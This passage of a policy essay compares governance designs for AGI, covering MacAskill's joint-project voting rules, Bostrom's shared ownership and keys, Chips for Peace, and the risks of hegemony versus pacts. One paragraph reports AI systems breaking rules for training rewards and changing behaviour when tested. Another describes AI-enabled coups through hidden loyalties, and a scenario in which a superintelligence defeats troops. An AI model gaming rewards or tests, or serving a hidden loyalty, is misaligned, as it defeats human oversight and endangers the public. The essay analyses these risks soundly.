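Like Intelsat, the project would start under interim terms. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. The timing is awkward for the allies because they would be renegotiating just when the United States might need them least.

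### Who would win the votes

The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would together own 15%. The project would reserve 10% for countries in good standing and sell the remaining 23% in stages to governments, companies and individuals. Votes would be allocated according to equity, but only countries could vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) defends this by arguing that other countries need influence over only a few decisions, and that the project will work faster if the United States runs it from day to day. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

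Shares that companies buy carry no votes, and the plan doesn't make clear whether the reserved 10% does. The two-thirds threshold may therefore restrain the United States less than it would if every share carried a vote. In that case, the United States would need another 14.7%, which is almost everything the other founders own.

| Who buys the 23% | Does the reserved 10% vote? | Voting shares | American share of the vote |
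|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Yes | 100 | 52.0% |
| Governments | No | 90 | 57.8% |
| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5% |
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6% |

The United States passes the two-thirds threshold alone whenever at least 22 of the 100 shares carry no vote, because its 52 shares are two-thirds of the remaining 78. If companies buy all of the available 23%, it has 52 of 77 votes. The same would be true on the first day if unsold shares carry no vote, since none of the 23% would have been sold yet.

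Only the founders' rule would then restrain the United States. It would need the support of five of its eight partners for a major decision, so any four could block one.

The draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's paper leaves that rule out. It requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions, including enforcing the treaty, amending it and deciding whether a non-member is in good standing. If companies held the 23%, the United States could rewrite the treaty by itself or cut another country off from AI trade. It could also change the provision that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person. The draft also omits the kill switches and divided weights.

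These gaps are probably oversights in a plan that MacAskill calls a work in progress. Drafters could easily close them by putting the founders' rule into the treaty and requiring two-thirds of all equity instead of two-thirds of the votes, so that 52% would never be enough. Intelsat's rule was more robust because it required support from other members however large the American share was.

### Open global investment and "Chips for Peace"

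Two other designs would leave AI development to companies. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that people and governments all over the world should be able to buy shares in the companies that build AGI. The host government, probably the American one, would still regulate these companies and could stop a dangerous project. But it would promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom argues that laws protecting property are better tested than any new treaty organisation, and that powerful people who owned shares would defend those laws.

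Bostrom considers this fairer than a project owned by the United States alone, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. An American national project would score 0.96 even if all Americans had equal stakes, while he estimates the figure for share ownership worldwide at 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and it reflects how profits would be divided more than who would have control. In his example, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000, so if founders' shares made up 1% of the total, the founders would have 91% of the votes. A foreign country that owned 20% of the company in ordinary shares, the highest national limit he suggests, would have less than 2%.

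*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club of states with three commitments. Members would regulate their own frontier AI to common safety standards, share its benefits (especially with poorer members), and keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from states that refused to join. An international organisation would set the standards, and its experts and the other members would check that each government was enforcing them. A government that failed to enforce them could lose its membership and its access to chips. O'Keefe thinks this could work because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

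| | Intelsat for AGI | Open global investment | Chips for Peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls AI | The United States on most matters, and at least six founders on major ones | Shareholders, within the host government's rules | Each government at home, under common standards |
| Who benefits | Investors and countries in good standing | Shareholders, and the host country through taxes | Members, with extra help for poorer ones |
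| Who is excluded | Countries that keep training frontier models | People with no money to invest | States that reject or break the standards |

The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025, which India objected to, resembled the exclusion part of Chips for Peace. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the rule hardly restricted a small set of close allies. But it was an American regulation, so even those allies had no vote on it. This episode shows why allies would ask for the formal procedures O'Keefe wanted to check the "unilateral impulses of more powerful member states".

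### If the United States decided to break the rules

Suppose the project in MacAskill's plan built AGI and an American president ordered troops to take over its data centres in the United States. The other founders could shut those centres down and keep the ones abroad. The president would have no complete copy of the weights, while any six of the eight partners could unlock and run the model without American consent. On paper this is a powerful deterrent, but it also gives Washington a reason to refuse the plan, or to insist that nobody can unlock the model without the American part.

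In practice the safeguards would be weaker. A data centre has to decrypt a model to run it, so guards or engineers inside the building might be able to copy it unless the chips prevented this. The president would also still have most of the world's AI chips, many of them outside the project, and the companies that had built the model. Those companies could train a replacement, perhaps within months. The kill switches would therefore give the allies time, which would help only if they could use it to bargain or to build their own system. The allies would also have to be willing to use the switches against the country that defends them.

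If any one founder could use the switch, New Zealand could stop the whole project over a trade dispute. Bostrom suggests giving several countries digital keys with which they regularly send permission to the data centres. If there were nine foreign countries and the machines needed permission from four, at least six would have to withhold it to stop them. An attacker would have to remove the system from the chips, which might take long enough for the allies to respond.

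Under Bostrom's model, a president would not need troops, because the Defense Production Act already lets the government compel companies to accept defence contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the act might also let the president direct computing power to a government project, effectively banning large training runs elsewhere. The act's reach is disputed. Foreign investors would keep their shares but lose their influence over the company's best work, and the June 2026 order showed how quickly a government can cut off foreign customers without taking anyone's property.

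Bostrom expects rich and influential shareholders to resist such a takeover. But he admits that an AGI company would be a more tempting target than an arms manufacturer, because it might make enormous profits while employing few people and putting many others out of work. Shareholders could also come to support the takeover if the government offered them a good price.

Chips for Peace has the least protection against its own leader. Expulsion would be a serious threat to Brazil, but the United States designs most of the chips that an expelled member would lose. The allies could withhold chipmaking machines and memory chips, but this would take months to have much effect and would hurt them too. O'Keefe acknowledges that governments may be lenient with their own leading companies for national security reasons. Since the current American government sets no limit on how fast its companies advance,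 the allies would first have to persuade it to adopt the standards.

Allies have forced the United States to back down over export controls before. In June 1982 Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions in November. The Europeans could not outvote him, but they acted together and already had the equipment he was trying to block. MacAskill similarly recommends that other democracies form a group before negotiating with the United States, as the Europeans did over Intelsat.

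Of the three designs, Intelsat for AGI would penalize defection most, if the treaty included the safeguards missing from its draft. Even then, it would be more reliable during steady progress than during an intelligence explosion, when a defector would have the most to gain and the allies would have the least time to react.

### How a self-limiting coalition would look from Beijing

Rules that protect Canada from the United States don't automatically protect China. Glaser (2019) criticises the idea of a liberal international order for focusing on relations among its members and neglecting their relations with other states. MacAskill's project could look more threatening to Beijing than a purely American one, since it would add the allies' money, talent and chip industries to American power and fund much larger training runs.

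MacAskill hopes that China would join, or at least stay in good standing. As a non-member in good standing, it would receive less than 1% of the equity, because half of the 10% reserve would be allocated by population and China has about a sixth of the world's people. It could also buy shares and voting rights. If it bought the whole 23%, China and the other founders could together deny the United States the two-thirds majority needed for major decisions, but Washington would be unlikely to allow a purchase that large. China would have no kill switch and no part of the weights. In return for its equity, it would have to stop training the models that could protect it if the coalition broke its promises. Amodei's entente had the same weakness.

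Ikenberry's history offers some hope that a rival might still value the coalition's internal limits. He argues that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to exploit their weakness. China might likewise prefer a project in which South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands, which all trade heavily with it, could help block a dangerous deployment. Blocking it would require the founders' rule, so the omission in the draft matters to China as well as to the allies. But Chinese leaders also know that NATO later expanded to Russia's borders over Moscow's objections.

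Bostrom's model would give China a stake in American success. He expects this to make a Chinese AGI project slightly less urgent, but not to end it. Western governments could also easily freeze China's shares in a crisis over Taiwan, as they froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

O'Keefe leaves open whether China should be a member of Chips for Peace. He warns that the framework would be much weaker without China if China learned to make advanced chips by itself. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation* adds that countries left out might form a rival coalition, and recommends admitting states that could become technologically independent even if they don't share the founders' values. China has since founded WAICO, which is still too weak to be such a coalition.

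A coalition could reassure China more by giving it a power it could use without American permission. For example, China could hold a key in a system like Bostrom's, which would let it stop the project only if several of America's allies agreed. China could not then shut down American AI by itself over Taiwan, but it would have more than a promise. It would probably also demand inspections to check that the project was running on the machines its key covered.

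## The risks of hegemony and of cooperation compared

Giving China a key to the coalition's data centres would make war less likely. But it would not stop terrorists from misusing AI, and a project that more governments could halt might act too slowly in an emergency. Every order reduces some dangers and increases others. The ratings below are rough judgements of each order's risks if it works about as well as its supporters hope.

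| Danger | Single hegemon | Leading coalition | Pact between rivals | Unregulated competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Medium | Medium | Low | High |
| Great-power war | High at first, then low | High at first, then low | Low | Medium, year after year |
| Tyranny | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Misuse by smaller actors | Medium | Medium | Low | High |
| Stagnation or bad decisions | High | Medium | High | Medium |

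### Loss of control over AI

A developer that fears a rival will overtake it tends to spend less time on safety tests. It also keeps its methods secret, so outsiders can't find its mistakes, and it stops sharing safety research. Even careful developers will disagree about which systems are safe. Rendall and colleagues point out that the least cautious one may then decide for everybody, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

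Suppose, for illustration, that five developers could each build a dangerous system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them builds it (1 − 0.9⁵). The chance falls to 10% under a hegemon with a single project, and to 1% under a pact that requires both American and Chinese approval. The real differences would be smaller, because experts who read the same research tend to make the same mistakes, but unregulated competition is clearly the most exposed to this danger.

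A hegemon escapes competitive pressure only once it is safely ahead, and gaining that lead would probably take an intelligence explosion. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* argues that existing safety methods might begin to fail when AI advances that quickly. Early success could also make people careless. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the way states have come to treat nuclear deterrence as if it will work forever.

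Developers do not fully control their strongest models today. Rendall and colleagues cite three reports from 2026 as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of the rewards used in training. OpenAI and the evaluation group METR each investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and the UK's AI Security Institute published the third report, on an incident of its own. People could still investigate these incidents afterwards, so humans had not permanently lost control, but a more capable system might have hidden the evidence better. Frontier models can also often tell when somebody is testing them, and they sometimes change their behaviour, which makes a good test result less reassuring. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

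This evidence suggests that extra time for safety work is valuable, which favours a pact if both sides keep it. A secret project that broke the pact could be worse than an open race, because its developers would be in a hurry and no outsider could check their work.

### Great-power war

A bid for hegemony is most dangerous before it succeeds, while nuclear-armed rivals can still attack to stop it. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might use only cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war small. That option could make an attack more likely.

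Force is also a poor way to create a world hegemon. Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, explains that states used to form when one group became militarily dominant and subdued its neighbors. Nuclear weapons block this path because they make states easier to destroy but much harder to conquer. A bid for hegemony might therefore cause a war and still fail to establish a hegemonic order.

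Unregulated competition creates a constant danger of war. Rendall and colleagues expect automated weapons to leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A cyberattack might also disable one side's forces without its knowledge, so both sides would enter a confrontation expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI that assumed its opponents were rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that the human officials avoided.

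The best argument for hegemony on this point is that it might replace a permanent danger with a temporary one. Suppose competition carries a 1% risk of great-power war every year, while a bid for hegemony carries a single 20% risk and then ends such wars. The total risk from competition is only about 10% after ten years, but it passes 20% after about 22 years and reaches 39% after 50. If a pact halved the yearly risk, the total would take about 45 years to reach 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a world government appeals more to people who think in centuries than to people who think in decades. The argument fails if the hegemon declines, because the world would then have taken the 20% risk and gone back to the yearly one.

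A coalition is harder to attack than a single state, and it leaves fewer countries outside to oppose it. But Forethought warns that excluded countries that feared a world government might steal the coalition's models, take shortcuts on safety or bomb its data centres. A pact includes the most dangerous rival from the start, so its main risk of war comes later, if one side thinks the other is cheating.

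### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Robot soldiers that obeyed whoever controlled them would remove this check. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners trying to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed within three days of starting.

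In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. An executive or engineer could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later bought, and activate it when they were in use everywhere. This would require the army to trust the systems, but not to support the coup. Or a small group could keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan the coup, hack its opponents and produce weapons.

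The essay *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* imagines that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The president sends troops to capture the data centres, but the superintelligence defeats them. Congress orders DARPA to hand over control, but DARPA refuses. The essay concludes that superintelligence would lead to a global dictatorship by default, whether a democracy or a totalitarian state built it.

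This conclusion assumes that one project has the only superintelligence and that the system obeys one person. A government could make both less likely by requiring several officials to approve important commands, giving courts and legislators their own AI, training military systems to refuse illegal orders, and letting outsiders check those systems for hidden loyalties. Such checks are not yet reliable, because models can often detect when they are being tested.

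Democracy could also decay without a coup. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) notes that rich countries built welfare states partly to prevent the socialist revolutions that industrialisation had made possible. Their elites also needed ordinary people to work and fight. If AI and robots did both, elites would lose much of their reason to pay for public schools or a basic income. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. A very rich elite might choose to be generous, since it could feed and house everyone for a tiny share of its wealth, but citizens could no longer force it to by going on strike.

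Officials can also obstruct a cruel order by delaying it or leaking it to a newspaper. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that automating officials' decisions could help create a "despotic Leviathan", a state that watches and controls its people far more closely than any earlier government could.

An order with a single hegemon is the most exposed to a coup, because seizing power in one capital could decide who rules everywhere. Davidson says in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* (European Center for Populism Studies) that the United States might one day have near-unilateral control of frontier AI.

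Members of a coalition could resist if one of their governments turned authoritarian. Forethought argues for a coalition on the grounds that going from one ruler to an electorate of 100 million multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while going from several hundred million to all eight billion multiplies it only by about ten. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. But the number of voters overstates how much a coalition protects people, because voters who can't see or stop what an AI project does have little control over it.

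Under a pact or open competition, China and others could still resist after a coup in Washington, as could the United States after a coup in Beijing. But both orders leave today's dictatorships in place, free to use AI against their own people.

### How a tyranny could become permanent

Totalitarian governments, which try to control nearly every part of life, killed more than 100 million people in less than a century, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum. The overview adds that war, resistance and failed succession have typically brought them down. A totalitarian government with advanced AI might remove all three threats.

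Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in 1945, but a worldwide tyranny would have no outside rival strong enough to fight it. Foreign countries also weaken tyrannies in peacetime by showing people that life can be better. East Germans, for example, could see this on West German television.

Resistance works when enough soldiers, officials and workers withdraw their help, and any of them may have relatives among the protesters. If AI did their jobs, a general strike would not halt that work, and AI could read every message to find the organisers before they met.

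Succession threatens a dictatorship because the dictator eventually dies, and the next one may want something different. Stalin's successors released most of his political prisoners, and within a few years of Mao's death China was introducing markets. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in Econlib (2005) that totalitarian governments find it hard to raise reliable heirs because, to keep up with freer countries, they have to expose future leaders to foreign ideas, which can destroy their faith in the system. Gorbachev toured Canadian farms in 1983, two years before he took power, and saw how much more productive they were than Soviet ones. Caplan concluded that the great technological danger was anything that solved the succession problem, and the great political danger was movement towards world government, which would remove the foreign ideas.

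AI might solve the succession problem in two ways. AI-driven medicine could keep a ruler alive for centuries, or the ruler could hand power to an AI system whose goals never changed. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that the second method could preserve a set of values for millions of years. A digital file can be copied any number of times without loss, because computers can compare copies and correct errors. The regime could store the original system in many places and run it again to see how it would answer new questions. Similar systems could police the society and one another.

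How much each change matters depends on which risks remain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dictatorship each year faces a 1% risk of losing a war, a 1% risk of a successful revolt and a 2% risk of failing over succession.

| Risks that remain | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| War, revolt and succession | 2% | Almost none |
| War only | 37% | Less than 1 in 10,000 |
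| None of the three, but a 0.01% yearly risk of something else | 99% | 90% |

AI could make a national dictatorship last much longer, but a foreign rival would still probably outlast it. A tyranny becomes effectively permanent only when its rivals disappear. This is the strongest reason to keep more than one centre of power in the world, even if one of them is unpleasant.

In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, William MacAskill lists several other developments that could fix the future for a very long time, including AGI-enforced institutions, the settlement of space and the ability of beings to redesign themselves. He thinks such technologies are fairly likely within our lifetimes, although he isn't very confident that these developments will happen. Redesign might matter most, because a ruler who could edit his own mind, or his subjects', could remove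 the doubts that have led some dictatorships to reform.

There is no direct evidence for permanent tyranny, because nobody has had the necessary technology. Every empire so far has ended, but all of them depended on mortal rulers and human soldiers. The members of the ruling group might also fight one another before they made their rule permanent. And a tyranny enforced by AI needs AI that reliably does what its rulers want, so failures to control AI would endanger them as well as everyone else. As developers get better at controlling AI, the risk from AI itself falls, but the者 risk of tyranny by the people who control it rises.

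### Whether an enforcement body could become the tyrant

Caplan thought attempts to prevent disasters might bring about a world totalitarian government. In a chapter he quotes in Econlib (2008), he guessed there was a 5% chance that such a government would emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. He worried that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government, and wrote that "unification itself is the greater threat". His evidence was that few problems in the twentieth century turned out to be as intolerable as people thought, and that radical cures were often worse. Caplan also thought AI was a much smaller threat than nuclear war, a view that was easier to hold in 2008 than it is now.

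People who worry about AI share part of this concern. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says that the world may need global monitoring and enforcement to stop misuse of powerful technologies, but that totalitarians could capture the institutions responsible for this. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that nobody could escape a bad world government by moving abroad.

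A cartel of governments is more likely to become tyrannical than a UN agency. In 1820 Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to intervene against revolutions in other states, and the next year an Austrian army restored the absolute monarchy in Naples. Two governments that jointly policed the world's AI might start by policing dangerous laboratories and go on to help each other identify dissidents. They could do this because they would already be monitoring researchers and computing. Since the two governments would be partners, people would also lose the protection against permanent tyranny that an outside rival provides.

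In *Bounding Power*, Deudney offers a way to avoid both anarchy and tyranny. Drawing on a tradition in republican thought whose high point was the founding of the United States, he argues that people are safe only when governments bind one another without creating a ruler above them all. One of his proposals for nuclear weapons is a global agency that would hold part of the launch codes and release it only under agreed conditions, so it could prevent a launch but not order one. Bostrom's shared keys for data centres apply a similar idea to AI.

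In the interview, Deudney describes practices of demobilisation, deceleration and deconcentration. States put fewer weapons on alert, slow the steps leading to their use and avoid gathering them under one command. Applied to AI, this would mean smaller military deployments, time for human review and no single world project. These practices would move the world out of anarchy without creating a world state.

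In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig argues that mutual restraint would fail because a global authority without a monopoly of force could not make a great power obey. Eventually a member would go rogue, and the authority would either collapse or go to war. He also thinks illiberal nuclear powers would see Deudney's liberal institutions as a peace on American terms and refuse to join. In 1946 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said that even a 99% guarantee against Soviet cheating was not enough. The American union that inspired Deudney had no monopoly of force either, and it broke down into a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people.

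Craig's solution, a world state that owns all nuclear weapons, is what Deudney and Caplan fear. If one hidden AI project could dominate the world, governments would want the near-certainty that the Joint Chiefs demanded. Mutual restraint has a much better chance if such a project could win only a temporary advantage.

The danger of tyranny also depends on which powers an enforcement body has. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for more than sixty years without threatening anyone's freedom, because it has no army and states can expel its inspectors. A body that ran the world's only superintelligence would have no such limits. The danger from an inspectorate that could shut down any chip on Earth would fall between these two, and would be much lower if several rival governments had to approve each shutdown.

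### Misuse by smaller actors

Terrorists and criminals have usually been held back more by a lack of skill than by a lack of bad intentions. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria over part of Tokyo, but it used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody became ill. Two years later its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. AI could give a much smaller group the expertise the cult lacked, once a capable model is public, stolen or cheap enough to build.

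Unregulated competition is the most exposed order, because companies competing for customers have reason to release models quickly, and no government can recall a model that people have downloaded. Bullock and colleagues call the possible end point an "absent Leviathan", in which private groups with AGI become so capable that governments lose their authority.

A hegemon could limit access to its own models but not to Chinese ones, unless it also controlled China. A coalition would have the same weakness. A pact between Washington and Beijing would cover most of the leading developers, and neither government would have much reason to break a commitment to keep biological weapons from terrorists. The protection would weaken as training got cheaper, so governments would need to build defences in the meantime, such as vaccines and secure software.

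The methods that prevent misuse can also help a tyrant. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) accepts that nobody should give an unverified stranger a tool for making pathogens, but argues that free people should decide openly what they give up for safety. It also argues that a democracy can't beat China at centralisation, since centralising does an authoritarian state no harm at home, and should rely on pluralism instead. This is a good argument against letting one company or agency control all AI, but pluralism doesn't require every model to be public. A country can have many developers who all check their customers.

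### Stagnation and bad decisions

A single decision-maker's mistakes affect everyone, and nobody can see how a different choice would have turned out. When Ming China stopped sending its great fleets across the Indian Ocean in the 1430s, no other Chinese state existed to continue the voyages. In Europe, Christopher Columbus could turn to Spain after the king of Portugal rejected him. A hegemon that banned a useful kind of AI, or misunderstood what made AI safe, could prevent the whole world from discovering the mistake.

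A pact's weakness is that it makes new projects harder to approve. If the American and Chinese inspectors in the earlier example each had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe system, a rule that required both approvals would reject it 19% of the time. The same rule would reduce the chance of approving a dangerous system from 10% to 1%. That is a good exchange if a dangerous system could kill everyone, but not if the worst likely accident is a bank failure and the rejected system would have cured a disease. A moratorium lasting decades carries the greatest risk of stagnation, and people would die in the meantime of diseases that advanced AI could have cured.

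Competition rarely stagnates, but it produces bad decisions of another kind, since each developer may go faster while wishing that everyone would slow down.

Rules that work at first can also become unfair later. Forethought wants fixed voting shares in a joint project, because otherwise a country could create millions of digital citizens to outvote the rest. But fixed shares could become very unfair as real populations changed. The planned renegotiation after AGI could correct this if the strongest member was still willing to take part.

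### How often an agreement must hold

Whether to race or make an agreement depends partly on how likely the other side is to keep it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing carries a 20% risk of disaster, such as war or loss of control. An agreement carries a 10% risk if both sides keep it and a 30% risk if one side secretly breaks it. If the chance that both keep it is *p*, the agreement's risk is 10*p* + 30(1 − *p*) per cent, which is lower than the risk of racing when *p* is above one half.

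Suppose that racing also carries a 10% risk of permanent tyranny and the agreement 3%, whether or not anyone breaks it. If the two outcomes are equally bad and only one of them can happen, the total risk is 30% for racing and (33 − 20*p*)% for the agreement. The agreement is then better if *p* is above 15%, so a government could sensibly sign it even if it expected the other side to cheat.

| Assumption | Racing | Agreement kept | Agreement broken | Chance of being kept that makes the agreement better |
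|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster only | 20% | 10% | 30% | Above 50% |
| Disaster and tyranny | 30% | 13% | 33% | Above 15% |
| A wide lead halves the risk of disaster from racing | 20% | 13% | 33% | Above 65% |
| A cheat might rule the world, so breaking the agreement carries a 20% risk of tyranny | 30% | 13% | 50% | Above 54% |
| The enforcement body raises the agreement's risk of tyranny to 15% | 30% | 25% | 45% | Above 75% |
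| Inspectors expose cheating early, which cuts the risk of disaster to 22% | 30% | 13% | 25% | Any chance |

The last four rows each change one assumption in the second row. If the wide lead and the dangerous enforcement body both applied, racing would carry a 20% risk and even a perfectly kept agreement would carry 25%, so racing would be better however trustworthy China was. If cheating were exposed early, the agreement would be better almost regardless of China's trustworthiness. Two people who agree about how trustworthy China is can therefore still disagree about signing, because one of them expects a lead to make racing safer or the enforcement body to become tyrannical.

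### What people value most

The example treats permanent tyranny as being as bad as a disaster. Someone who ignored tyranny would sign only if the agreement would hold more than 50% of the time, and someone who thought tyranny half as bad as a disaster would need it to hold more than 32.5% of the time. Anyone who thought tyranny at least one and a half times as bad as a disaster would sign even if cheating were certain, because the race carries a much higher risk of tyranny.

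Someone who cares most about preventing extinction will usually want whichever order slows AI down most reliably. That could be a strict pact or, if a pact looked impossible, a careful hegemon. They might accept intrusive inspections and some risk of oppression, because people who survive under a bad government may one day replace it.

That reasoning fails if the bad government can't be replaced. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord classes an unrecoverable dystopia with extinction, since both destroy humanity's future. People who share this view have good reason to oppose both a single hegemon and a world body with its own superintelligence. They can support a pact that preserves several separate powers, and some would prefer open competition to any global authority, even if it made war more likely.

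Valuing national independence can reverse the ranking again. During the Cold War, the slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed willingness to risk nuclear war rather than lose to communism. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. In the example, suppose a country thinks the agreement has a 40% chance of ending its independence and racing has a 20% chance. If it considers lost independence half as bad as extinction, the agreement needs more than a 65% chance of holding, instead of 15%, to be better than racing. If it considers lost independence as bad as extinction, even an agreement certain to hold would be worse than racing.

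The same order can also look different from different countries. To a Canadian, American hegemony might mean some loss of independence but probably not tyranny, whereas Chinese leaders would fear that it would end their rule. A Chinese dissident might welcome that outcome, and could fear a pact between the United States and China more than a race, because a pact that kept the peace might also keep the Chinese government in power.
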